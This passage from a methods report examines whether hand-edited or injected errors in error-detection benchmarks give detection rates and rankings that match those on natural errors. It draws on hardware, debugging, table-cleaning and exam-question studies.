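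The evidence on rankings is limited. The researchers list 59 usable generated CondaQA questions, so each question is worth 1.7 percentage points, and most models' scores differ by only a few questions. GPT-4o's 84.1% does not match any whole number of correct answers out of 59, so it may come from a different subset.

The difference in difficulty on DROP is probably exaggerated too. The crowd-written questions in the comparison were an unusually hard sample. On 1,000 questions from the original test set, GPT-4o scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The researchers also kept a generated question only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the answer, which may have removed some of the harder questions. They do not describe applying this filter to the crowd-written questions.

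If the pattern carries over to error detection, errors that people write will be harder to catch than errors that a model writes, and a benchmark's score will fall as *h* rises. It may not carry over, because the editor keeps most of the model's solution, the mistake the editor adds may be quite obvious, and answering a question is a different task from finding an error. It is safer to say that validity and difficulty are separate properties. Even if reviewers confirm that every edited item contains its requested error, the edited items may be easier or harder than the others.

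Studies of exam questions for people also disagree on the direction of the difference. Many measure discrimination, or how well a question separates strong candidates from weak ones. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took an online test. The AI-written questions had a mean discrimination of 0.19, compared with 0.29 for the human-written ones. Discrimination was below the usual minimum of 0.20 for 56% of the AI-written questions and 26% of the human-written ones.

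*Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that AI-written questions were easier but did not differ significantly in discrimination. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), a field study, AI-written questions were again easier than questions from standardized tests, but they probably discriminated slightly better (the researchers put the probability at about 85%). A benchmark maker therefore has no good reason to assume a particular value, or even a particular sign, for *E* − *M*.

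Researchers could measure the effect of hand-editing by taking a random sample of the drafts in which the generator produced the requested error, and having editors write the same type of error into correct solutions to the same questions. They would then run every detector on both the generated and the human error for each question. With 100 such pairs, if a detector's verdict differed on 30 of them, the 95% interval for the difference in detection rates would be about 11 percentage points either side of the estimate.

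This would measure the effect of who wrote the error. It would not show whether the questions generators fail on are inherently harder, because the sample would contain only questions on which the generator succeeded.

### Edits concentrated in hard error types

Hand-edited items bunch together in the types of error that generators find hard. The natural control is to report detection rates by error type and edit status together. For the 100-item example, with editors writing structural errors that the detector catches 30% of the time, the report would look like this:

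| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic slips | 90% of 45 items | 90% of 5 items |
| Structural errors | 50% of 25 items | 30% of 25 items |

The table separates the effect of item type from the effect of editing, but a benchmark of this size cannot measure the effect of editing well. The 20-point difference between edited and unedited structural errors has a 95% interval of about 27 points either side. To detect a difference of that size reliably, researchers would need roughly 90 edited and 90 unedited items of the same type. Researchers with smaller benchmarks should still publish the counts, since others can combine them with results from elsewhere.

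Filtering adds to the imbalance. Xi and colleagues report that for one set of generated errors in FLAWS, the filter against easy errors kept between 4% and 28%, depending on the type, and removed nearly all implementation errors. If editors refilled the nearly empty categories, almost every item in them would be hand-edited, and hand-edited items could not be compared with generated ones of the same type. Keeping a few generated items in every category, even if that takes many attempts, avoids this.

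Detection rates for a type of error also depend on the detector's instructions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models judged chains of reasoning that contained injected errors. The judge caught 31% of omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and 79% when the instructions listed the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. Instructions that singled out omissions raised detection to 90%, but also raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 50%. The judge caught more than 75% of contradictions and invented facts under every set of instructions.

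Suppose most of a benchmark's edited items were omissions. *E* would be far lower than *M* with the general instructions but nearly equal to it with the list of types, even though the items were the same. Researchers who compare edited and unedited items therefore need to publish the exact instructions and, ideally, repeat the comparison with a second set of instructions.

### Writing style that gives away the label

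If people edit only the flawed answers, traces of editing become a sign that an answer is flawed. For example, in a benchmark with 100 flawed and 100 correct answers, people might edit 30 of the flawed answers and none of the correct ones. A detector that recognises the editors' style flags all 30 without finding their errors. If it also catches 53 of the other 70 flawed answers by finding their errors, its detection rate is 83%.

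The detector's false alarm rate would normally reveal such a shortcut, but here it stays at 10% because no correct answer has the editors' style. If the same editors had also reworked 30 of the 100 correct answers, the detector would have flagged those 30 and 7 of the other 70, for a false alarm rate of 37%. When correct and flawed answers are edited equally, the trace of editing remains but does not help identify flawed answers, and a detector that relies on it raises more false alarms.

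An editor might reword a step in a correct answer or write a formula in an equivalent form. These changes should resemble the edits to flawed answers in length and position, and someone has to check afterwards that the answer is still correct. In GPQA Diamond Plus, experts revised correct solutions too, but much less often than flawed ones.

Some evidence suggests that hand edits measurably change machine-written text. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) reviews research on programs for detecting such text. In an experiment by Artemova and colleagues on about 6,500 texts, expert editing made machine-written text harder to recognise. In another, by Baumler and colleagues, 81 participants edited a model's text. The edited texts moved towards each participant's own style but stayed closer to the model's style than to the participant's unaided writing.

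An edited answer may therefore resemble neither an ordinary model answer nor an ordinary human one. A change of style midway through a solution could also reveal which step was edited, which would inflate scores for locating errors as well as for detecting them. Neither experiment tested whether an error detector uses such clues.

Researchers can test for artifacts by training a simple classifier to guess the label from only part of each item. Liu and colleagues did this with their sentence pairs, whose labels describe how the two sentences relate. A classifier that sees only one sentence should do no better than chance, which is 33.3% for three equally common labels. Given only the second sentence, the classifier scored 41.6% on their dataset and 49.6% on an older, human-written dataset of the same size. The dataset that the model and workers produced together had weaker artifacts than the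 human-written one, but it still had some.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found similar artifacts in three datasets that models had written. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the other model-written datasets than on a human-written one. The researchers also looked for individual words that give away the label. For a word *w* and a label *l*, they calculated

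*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*),

the share of texts containing the word that have that label. In the model-written data, "There" with a capital letter was a strong sign that the second sentence followed from the first. It was not such a sign in the human-written data.

People and models can leave different artifacts in items with the same label. A classifier trained mostly on unedited items might miss the editors' artifacts, so researchers should run the test separately on edited and unedited items. They can also train a classifier to tell edited flawed answers from unedited ones. If it succeeds within a single error type, the two groups differ in a way that a detector could use.

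For error detection, the usual test of hiding the question needs care. A classifier can detect the error in "4 × 3 = 11" without seeing the question, and the benchmark is supposed to measure that ability. Using a simple classifier avoids most of this problem. A program that only counts words cannot check arithmetic, so if it predicts the label well, it must be using vocabulary, length or some similar feature. A stronger model's success would be ambiguous, as it was when McAleese and colleagues looked for signs of tampering in code.

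Automated tools can help check multiple-choice items. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses language models as judges to look for shortcuts and badly written questions. The paper first compared the judgments of 23 models with human labels, because an unreliable judge could miss these flaws.

### Edits tuned against one detector

An editor who sees a detector's replies can keep rewriting an item until the detector misses the error. In the extreme case, that detector scores 0% on the edited items. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of unedited errors, and editors rewrite 30% of the items until the first detector misses all the errors in them. The first detector then scores 56% overall. If the second catches 60% of the edited errors, it scores 74% overall. The 18-point gap would come entirely from which detector the editors used.

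Tuning can happen even if the editors never see a detector's output. Bartolo and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions about short Wikipedia passages, with help from a generator that suggested questions. In one setting the workers saw the suggestions that the generator rated most likely, and in another they saw the ones on which a question-answering model had done worst. Nobody told the workers how the suggestions had been chosen, and they weren't trying to beat a model in either setting.

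| Suggestions shown to workers | Model's error rate on finished questions | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63% | 57.2 seconds |
| Most likely | 0.62% | 37.5 seconds |
| Worst for the model | 4.02% | 55.6 seconds |

The choice of starting drafts made the model's error rate more than six times as high. When workers also saw the model's replies, earned a bonus for beating it and received suggested answers, the error rate reached 9.53%. The researchers used this same model to choose the suggestions, so these rates do not measure how much harder the questions were for other models.

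Hand-edited benchmarks have the same weakness if researchers send editors only the drafts that survived a difficulty filter. The items then reflect the blind spots of the model used in the filter, whatever the editor does next. Researchers can fix this by running the main comparison on detectors not used in filtering or editing, and reporting results for the model used for tuning separately. Models from the same developer may share its blind spots, so at least some of the detectors should come from other developers. Researchers could also tune different items against different models and check whether each model does unusually badly on the items tuned against it.

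### Editors who set their own labels

The person who writes an error into an item usually also writes its label, and may describe the error they meant to make instead of the one they made. A second person should therefore review each edited item, but benchmark builders sometimes review edited items less than the rest.

*DIFFQG* (2023) is a dataset of questions about factual differences between two versions of a passage. Annotators found 759 factual changes and replaced or edited the generated question for 494 of them (65%). At least two annotators agreed on each question that was accepted unchanged, but nobody checked the human-written questions in the same way. The researchers later estimated from a sample of 50 that another annotator would have written an equivalent question in about 85% of cases. This is reassuring evidence that people can produce similar questions, but it doesn't confirm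 that each question in the dataset is sound.

In an error-detection benchmark, uneven review could leave more false labels among the edited items, which would lower *E* and make those items look harder than they are.

People are also poor reviewers of their own work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) asked raters to revise existing lists of translation errors. They changed their own earlier lists least, other people's lists more, and lists from an automatic system most. Part of this pattern could be legitimate, since a rater's own list already reflects that rater's standards and the automatic lists may have been worse. But the researchers also found that a main benefit of a second pass was the chance to find errors the first had missed, and a rater who makes fewer changes can add fewer of those errors.

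The reviewer should not know at first the item's label or whether someone edited it. One way to do this is to mix edited answers with correct and unedited ones, and have the reviewer read each question and answer and record any error they find. The reviewer then sees the editor's label and decides whether it is right.

The second stage matters because when a reviewer finds no error, the answer may be correct or the error may be subtle. If researchers discarded every item in which the blind reviewer found no error, they would remove the hardest valid items and make the benchmark easier. Researchers should record both verdicts.

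Reviewers should also check that an edit has not changed what the item tests. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a pilot by Firoozi and colleagues in which a model revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions flawless, but only 14 kept the intended content, so at least 3 of the flawless ones tested something else. A person editing by hand might make the same mistake when replacing a conceptual error with a slip that is easier to write.

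If researchers cannot have a person review everything, they can begin with the items on which automatic checkers disagree. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) used two models to check generated edits to paragraphs of research papers. The author examined 30 disputed edits and found 13 invalid and one uncertain, together 46.7% of the sample (95% interval 28.3% to 65.7%). Of the 13 invalid edits, five changed a claim, three changed a claim's strength, four were incoherent and one removed the wrong material. A sample of undisputed items still needs checking, because two models can make the same mistake.

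### What to release

Most of these controls depend on information about individual items. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely publish the test conditions, the content of each item, every model's response to it, and the score for each response. They have started a public collection called OpenEval, which holds more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses.

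A benchmark with hand-edited items needs a record of the editing as well. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* recommends that studies keep both the original and the revised item, distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones, and obtain judgments from people who do not know which version they are reading. For the flower-bed problem, a full provenance record might look like this:

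| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requested error | Use the wrong formula in step 2 |
| Generator's step 2 | Area = (8 × 5) ÷ 2 = 20 |
| Requested error present in the draft? | No |
| Reason for the edit | Repair a failed item |
| Edited text | Step 2: Area = 8 × 5 = 40. Step 3: 40 × 3 = $120 |
| Editor | Editor 2 |
| Models consulted during editing | None |
| Reviewer's verdict before seeing the label | Wrong formula in step 2 |
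| Reviewer's verdict after seeing the label | Label correct |

Anyone with this record and each detector's responses can calculate *h*, *M* and *E* for every type of error, and can repeat the analysis without the edited items or without one editor's work.

Jiang and colleagues calculate an item's discrimination as the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. If the correlation is near zero or negative, strong models do no better on the item than weak ones, and its label may be wrong. Across 72 models and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they found that some items discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them. Comparing the discrimination of edited and unedited items would show whether editing tends to produce poorly discriminating items.

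They also looked for groups of items on which models succeed or fail together. A set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which should have formed one group, but it formed three, which largely matched the animal in the correct answer. The models' scores apparently depended in part on which animals they tended to name. If the items in an error-detection benchmark split into hand-edited and unedited groups in the same way, even within one type of error, the score would partly reflect how models respond to editing. The method needs results from dozens of models, many more than have been tested on most error-detection benchmarks.

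The usual objection to publishing items is that developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy gives an advantage to whoever holds the data, and that open items help outsiders discover such training. Training on provenance records would be a more serious problem, because they contain the location of every error and the text from before the edit. Researchers who keep their items private can still publish the number of edited and unedited items of each type, and each detector's detection rate on both.

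## Whether injected errors predict performance on natural errors

A hand-edited item can contain exactly the requested error and be correctly labeled, yet still be unlike the mistakes a detector will be used to catch. In the flower-bed problem, an editor might replace the triangle formula with the rectangle formula. If models rarely confuse the two formulas on such questions but often misread units, a high detection rate on the edited items is weak evidence that the detector will catch the models' real mistakes.

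Three things may or may not carry over from injected errors to natural ones: the detection rate, the ranking of detectors, and the mix of error types. The first and third are connected. For each type of error *t*, let *i*ₜ and *n*ₜ be its share of the injected and natural errors, and let *I*ₜ and *N*ₜ be the detector's detection rates on them. Then

natural rate − injected rate = Σ *n*ₜ (*N*ₜ − *I*ₜ) + Σ (*n*ₜ − *i*ₜ) *I*ₜ.

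The first sum is the effect of natural errors being harder or easier than injected errors of the same type. The second is the effect of the benchmark having the wrong mix of error types.

On the benchmark with equal numbers of arithmetic slips and structural errors, the detector catches 90% of the slips and 50% of the structural errors, or 70% overall. If 80% of natural errors are structural, and the detector catches 90% of natural slips but only 40% of natural structural errors, it catches 50% of natural errors overall. Of the 20-point drop, 12 points come from the different mix of errors and 8 from natural structural errors being harder to detect. A researcher who knows the natural mix can correct for the 12 points by reweighting the benchmark results, but measuring the other 8 requires testing the detector on natural errors.

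### Detection rates

The closest comparison comes from computer hardware. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models on reviewing short programs that describe circuits. Given a specification and one program, each model had to decide whether the program met the specification. For each of 42 designs, there was a correct program and two faulty ones. One faulty program had a natural bug, which a Qwen2.5-Coder model made while trying to write correct code. The other had a synthetic bug, which an automatic tool made by changing one operator in the correct program. In simulation, the correct programs passed their tests and the faulty ones failed.

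The twelve models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). They were therefore about three times as likely to miss a natural bug, although the detection rates, 94.4% and 98.2%, look similar. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one synthetic bug and no natural ones.

The false alarm rate was nearly the same in the natural condition (22.0%) and the synthetic one (20.6%), as expected, since both used the same correct programs. The 1.4-point difference mostly reflects variation in the models' verdicts from one run to the next.

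The 504 verdicts on each kind of bug are weaker evidence for the gap than 504 independent verdicts would be, because they cover only 42 bugs. A few hard bugs that fooled several models could have produced much of the difference, and Mahmud's pooled significance test does not allow for this because it counts every verdict separately. No individual model's accuracy differed significantly between the two kinds after correction for multiple tests. The gap remains without the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which missed 9 natural bugs and 4 synthetic ones. The other models had 19 natural misses and 5 synthetic ones, out of 462 verdicts on each kind.

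The size of the gap between synthetic and natural bugs depends on what the tool changed. Across the full set of 50 synthetic bugs, the models missed the bug 6 out of 120 times (5.0%) when the tool had swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, and 4 out of 480 times (0.8%) for all other changes. A benchmark built only from conditional swaps might have made synthetic bugs look about as hard as natural ones.

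Similar detection rates can also mislead if the detector rejects nearly everything. On the 42 designs, GPT-4.1 rejected more than 40% of the correct programs, so it would flag many faulty programs of either kind without identifying the defects. Mahmud used other models to judge the explanations for 1,309 correct detections on a larger set of 114 faulty programs, and a person reviewed the explanations judged false. About 94% of the detections identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty programs but correctly explained only 41%.

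A person or a language model can write subtler bugs than a tool that changes operators. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) had language models change a line in a correct program, kept the changes that made the program fail its tests, and combined up to four of them in one program. In an earlier pilot with operator changes, leading models passed the tests at least 90% of the time, which left little room to compare them.

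The benchmark tests whether models can fix bugs, so its scores are not detection rates. They still show how much depends on who injects the error. Averaged over the models that did the debugging, the share of bugs fixed was:

| Model that wrote the bugs | Programs | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 1,809 | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,937 | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,988 | 67.6% |

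The range is more than 15 points, although all three generators followed the same procedure. Injected errors therefore have no single level of difficulty to compare with that of natural ones. Even if one generator's bugs matched the natural rate, another's might not.

Filtering also lowers scores. The researchers began with 7,589 programs and removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had fixed perfectly. Every model scored between 4 and 11 points lower on the remaining programs. The filter made the benchmark more useful for comparing strong models, but the published scores depend partly on where the researchers set the threshold.

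Another possible remedy is to train the generator on natural errors. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* for errors in data tables, such as missing values, misspellings and impossible numbers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which they named TableEG, on labelled errors from 12 real datasets. They then ran three existing error-detection programs on tables with real errors and on clean versions into which TableEG had inserted errors.

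The table gives each program's detection rate, the share of errors it found. Liu and colleagues weighted the rates by the frequency of each error type. Holistic did not finish the Marketing table within a day.

| Table | Raha: generated | Raha: real | Holistic: generated | Holistic: real | Horizon: generated | Horizon: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 85% | 94% | 78% | 83% | 54% | 80% |
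| Movie | 89% | 96% | 10% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Company | 94% | 73% | 2% | 1% | 83% | 36% |
| Marketing | 49% | 31% | – | – | 12% | 14% |

Detection rates on TableEG's errors match those on real errors less closely than Liu and colleagues conclude. The average difference across the 11 comparisons is about 13 points, and for Horizon on the Company table it is 47. Several of the small differences are between rates near zero, and a tool that does badly on both kinds of error will have similar rates however different the errors are. Generated errors were easier to find in 4 comparisons and harder in 7, so a researcher could not correct the rates by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

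The hardware study and the table study therefore do not support a general rule that injected errors are easier, whereas in McAleese and colleagues' study people found inserted bugs harder than natural ones. It is safest to assume that a detection rate on injected errors applies only to those errors, and that the rate on natural errors could be well above or below it.

### Rankings

A ranking of detectors can stay the same when detection rates change, if every detector's rate changes by about the same amount. This happened when *Precise Debugging Benchmark* removed the easy programs. The order of the nine models stayed the same on all three measures: the share of bugs fixed, the share of edits that were necessary, and the share of programs that passed their tests. Some stability was inevitable because about three quarters of the programs were in both sets.

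In the hardware study, the twelve models also ranked similarly by accuracy on natural and synthetic bugs, with no model moving more than two places. Some of this similarity was inevitable, because the same correct programs made up half of each test set and most of the differences between models came from false alarms on those programs.

The study's miss counts alone can separate one poor reviewer from the rest, but they can't show whether synthetic bugs would rank the better models in the same order as natural bugs. Llama 3.3 70B came last on both kinds of bug. Eleven models missed between 0 and 3 of the 42 natural bugs, so one bug could move a model several places. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the only model to catch every natural bug, but it missed a synthetic one. Six others caught every synthetic bug and missed one to three natural ones.

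Differences in instructions can matter more than the origin of the bugs. By default, Mahmud had models give a verdict and then a reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the program's behaviour before its verdict, its accuracy on the 114 pairs of correct and faulty programs rose from 69.7% to 86.0%, and its false alarm rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%. However, the share of bugs it missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. That increase is larger than the gap between the miss rates for natural and synthetic bugs. A ranking made under one set of instructions may not hold under another, even with the same errors.

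For tables, the three programs ranked in the same order on generated errors as on real ones in all four datasets, whether ranked by the share of errors found or by F1, a score that also penalises false alarms. This is better evidence than the hardware ranking because the generated and real errors were different items. However, most of the gaps between the programs are so large that even unrealistic errors could reveal them. In the Movie table, for example, Raha found 96% of the real errors and Horizon found 3%. The Flight table is a more useful test because Holistic and Horizon were only 3 points apart on real errors. They ranked in the same order on the generated errors, but were 24 points apart.

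The third comparison of rankings has a problem with its reference set. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested three models on 40 programs from DebugBench, an older collection, to see whether its results would hold on bugs that were not its own.

| Model | Bugs fixed, main benchmark | Bugs fixed, DebugBench | Passed tests, main benchmark | Passed tests, DebugBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 89.4% | 78.1% | 85.0% |
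| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 71.7% | 74.0% | 76.1% | 90.0% |

The three models rank in the same order by bugs fixed on both benchmarks, but Gemini drops from first to last by tests passed. The DebugBench percentages for tests passed correspond to 34, 35 and 36 programs out of 40, however, so the models are effectively tied there. The clearest match between the benchmarks is that GPT-5.1-Codex made far more unnecessary edits than the other two. Its share of necessary edits was about 32 points below theirs on the main benchmark and about 17 points below on DebugBench.

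The paper presents this as a test on naturally occurring bugs, but it also describes DebugBench as a human-validated synthetic benchmark. If the second description is right, the test compares two sets of injected bugs. It would still be useful for showing that the pattern doesn't depend on one team's injection method, but it would provide no evidence about natural errors.

### The mix of errors

Rule-based injection produces a narrow mix of errors. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* sorts programming bugs into 23 kinds, only 10 of which two standard tools can produce by default. The tools flip comparisons and swap arithmetic signs, but they do not add bugs such as a call to a function that a newer version of a library has removed. Language models can write such bugs, and a person editing by hand could too.

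A wider range does not guarantee realistic proportions. In the table study, Liu and colleagues compared where real and generated errors occurred. Let *p*(*c*) be the share of real errors in column *c* of a table and *q*(*c*) the share of generated errors. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is the average over all columns of

min(*p*(*c*), *q*(*c*)) / max(*p*(*c*), *q*(*c*)).

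The score equals 1 if the two distributions are identical. If a table has two columns and the first contains 80% of the real errors but only 60% of the generated ones, the score is (0.60 / 0.80 + 0.20 / 0.40) / 2, or about 0.63.

| Generator | Flight | Beers |
|---|---|---|
| TableEG | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| BART, a rule-based program | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo put its errors in very different places from the real ones, and on the Beers table it did worse than fixed rules. A newer model might do better. Training on real errors helped a lot, but the 0.40 for Beers is still a poor match, and both tables were among TableEG's training datasets. A researcher with enough labelled natural errors to train such a generator could also use some of them directly as test items.

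Liu and colleagues also measured how closely each generated change resembled the nearest real ones. TableEG averaged 78%, compared with about 50% for each of the others. The score uses TableEG's internal representation of the text, which may favour TableEG because it was trained on the real errors. The detector results are more convincing because the detectors were independent of TableEG.

The mix of error types matters most when performance varies widely between types. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) introduces a benchmark in which AI agents trace a wrong figure in a database back to its cause. For example, a revenue total may be a few per cent too low because an exchange rate several steps earlier is a day out of date. A program injects one of 21 kinds of fault into a working system, so the cause is known without human labelling.

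Seven proprietary models named the right cause 48% of the time on average. For the average model, 18% of those correct answers came after the agent had inspected less than half of the evidence path that the benchmark accepts. This rate varied sharply with the kind of fault and the number of steps between the cause and the visible symptom. A real company whose faults mostly arise one step from the symptom could therefore see very different results from one whose faults arise five steps away, even if every injected fault was realistic.

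How often a model's alarms are right also depends on the share of answers that are flawed. Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of correct and flawed answers, but most answers in ordinary use may be correct. In Mahmud's main results, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 96.5% of the bugs with a false alarm rate of 1.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 100% with a false alarm rate of 13.2%. On a balanced set, 98% of Haiku's alarms and 88% of Flash's are right. If only 5% of the programs had bugs, these figures would fall to about 74% and 29%. Each model's detection and false alarm rates are the same in both cases, but with so few bugs, an engineer would soon learn to ignore most of Flash's warnings.

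Hand-editing lets researchers control the mix of error types, but they still have to find out what mix to aim for. If the plan calls for equal numbers of each type, an editor who fills every gap will produce that equal mix, which may not match how often each type occurs naturally.

### Natural errors also need checking

A benchmark of natural errors can have false labels too. Researchers usually infer a natural error from a test, a complaint or a reader's judgement, and any of these can be wrong.

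Mahmud's first set had 120 supposedly faulty programs, each of which had failed a simulation test. Inspection showed that six of them behaved correctly. Three contained a deliberate time delay that made the simulated output arrive late, and the other three differed from the reference only in how the simulator handled the moment before the circuit started. These six programs accounted for 59 of the 118 misses across the twelve models.

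A correct program labeled "buggy" poses the same problem as a failed item that the generator solved correctly, and the formula from the start of this report describes it well. Six of the 120 programs labeled "buggy", or 5%, were correct. The models caught 95.7% of the 114 real bugs but accepted these six programs 82% of the time, close to the 76% rate for other correct programs. The measured detection rate was therefore 0.95 × 95.7% + 0.05 × 18%, or 91.8%.

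The false labels also made most reviewers seem to have a blind spot for one generator's mistakes. Ten of the natural bugs came from a fine-tuned generator, and most reviewers seemed to miss between 30% and 50% of them. Three of the ten were the falsely labeled programs with time delays. After Mahmud removed those three, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none. Leaving the false labels in would also have exaggerated how much harder natural bugs are than synthetic ones. Researchers who find such a gap should check the natural labels before they conclude that the injected errors are unrealistic.

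Using natural errors takes other work besides checking. Mahmud started with 274 recorded model failures and excluded 23 because their files gave away the answer or did not run properly. Keeping one bug per design cut the remaining 251 to 103, and removing the six false bugs left 97. The source collection had already paired each failure with a correct program and a set of tests. Without those, people would have had to search each program for errors, as Pandit and colleagues' annotators did with mathematical solutions.

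Besides injecting faults, Kwok and colleagues collected natural ones by searching public software projects for past repairs. They kept a repair only if the version before it reproduced the problem and the version after it did not. This confirms that there was a fault and that the repair fixed it, without an expert having to read the code. The method can find only faults that somebody noticed, repaired and recorded in public, so it misses the ones that are hardest to notice. It also works only where a program can rerun the system, and there is no equivalent test for a flawed legal argument or medical explanation.

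Natural errors also depend on the models and conditions that produced them. The bugs in the hardware study came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, and newer models may make different mistakes. Semi-natural collections save annotators from reading hundreds of correct answers, but their mix of errors reflects the conditions researchers chose as well as the model. *Mycelium* therefore treats a score as a property of the detector and benchmark together, and scores from two benchmarks as directly comparable only if their labels, units, metrics and items are similar enough.

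Scores for locating an error are especially hard to compare between injected and natural errors. An editor knows which step they changed, but several people marking a false statement in natural text may choose different boundaries. In "the bridge opened in 1931", one person might mark only the year and another the whole clause. *Mycelium* measures this disagreement on 154 English answers that several people had marked. In 22.3% of the annotation pairs that differed, both people marked the same number of passages, and one person's marks lay inside the other's.

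The researchers then scored each annotator's marks as if they were a detector's output. They scored the marks against two references, the text that most of the other annotators had marked and the text that at least one of them had marked.

| Scoring rule | Majority reference | Combined reference |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries must match exactly | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Overlap in characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
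| A mark inside the reference counts as correct | 0.41 | 0.75 |

The same marks scored anywhere from 0.07 to 0.75 depending on the scoring rule and the reference. A detector could therefore appear much worse at locating natural errors than injected ones only because the natural errors have less clear boundaries. Researchers who compare the two need to use the same scoring rule for both, and should have people mark the injected errors without seeing the editor's label. That would show how much of the difference comes from unclear boundaries.

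### Why the results differ, and how hand-editing fits in

The studies differ in the size of the injected change. Mahmud's tool altered one operator, a bug that is easy to see and perhaps easy to look for. TableEG could replace a film's title with another real title, so the cell would look normal on its own. Reviewing a circuit, repairing a program and finding bad cells in a table also require different abilities, so there is no reason to expect the same gap between natural and injected errors in all three.

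The text around the error may also matter. Mahmud suggests that natural bugs are harder to catch because they sit in code that a model generated to look right, whereas an operator change is a single visible alteration to a correct program. Many hand-edited items resemble the operator change. When a generator solves the problem despite its instructions, the editor puts an error into an answer whose other steps all support the correct result. In a natural mistake, the earlier steps may already support the error. For example, the model may misdescribe the shape of the flower bed before using the wrong formula. An editor who may change only the faulty step and the values after it cannot add such earlier mistakes.

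*Precise Debugging Benchmark* includes a small experiment on the effect of having different authors for the code and the bugs. Models rewrote correct programs in their own style, and then either the same model or a different one added bugs.

| Program and bug | Necessary edits | Bugs fixed | Passed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 73.0% | 83.1% | 76.2% |
| Rewritten, bug from the same model | 76.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% |
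| Rewritten, bug from a different model | 75.8% | 86.8% | 74.8% |

When one model wrote the program and another wrote the bug, models fixed practically the same share of bugs as when one model wrote both, but the share of programs that passed their tests was 1.6 points lower. The researchers read this as a sign that mixed authorship makes debugging harder, but the difference is too small to support that with a sample of about 500 programs. The result is mildly reassuring for hand-editing, since changing authors mid-program did not have a large effect. However, the task was repair, and both authors were models. A person's style may stand out more than another model's.

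Injected errors that look natural to people may still not predict performance on natural errors. In the same project, programmers with more than five years of Python experience saw 100 of the benchmark's programs mixed with 100 from DebugBench, and guessed whether each bug was natural or injected by a model. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% interval 48.1% to 61.7%), which is not significantly different from chance but is also consistent with a modest ability to tell the two apart. If DebugBench's bugs are synthetic too, we would expect near-chance accuracy however unnatural both sets are.

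Only detectors' results on both injected and natural bugs can show whether performance on one kind carries over to the other. Even a sound test of whether people can tell the two kinds apart would measure something different. People might be unable to tell them apart even when a model finds one kind much easier, perhaps because it has seen many similar bugs in training. People might also recognise injected bugs by a feature that has no effect on how hard they are to find.

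None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hand-editing. The closest evidence comes from 17 of the 114 faulty programs in Mahmud's main set, where engineers inserted the faults by hand. The models did worse on the pairs from that source, but those programs averaged about 49 lines, compared with 26 for most of the natural bugs. They were also newer, so models were less likely to have seen them in training. None of the 17 designs had a natural bug for comparison.

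A direct test could add natural errors to the paired comparison of generated and human-written errors. It would need questions that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes gets wrong. The generator and the editor would each insert the model's natural error into a copy of its correct answer. Comparing detection rates on the natural and hand-edited versions would show whether hand-edited errors predict performance on natural ones.

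Such a test would have to be large to detect a small effect. Detecting a gap like the one in the hardware study (28 misses against 9 in 504) for a single detector with 80% power could take around 400 questions, nearly ten times the 42 designs in that study. A gap of 15 or 20 points would need far fewer. A benchmark maker with only a few dozen natural errors can therefore check for a serious failure of transfer, but cannot confirm that the hand-edited items give the right detection rate to within a few points.
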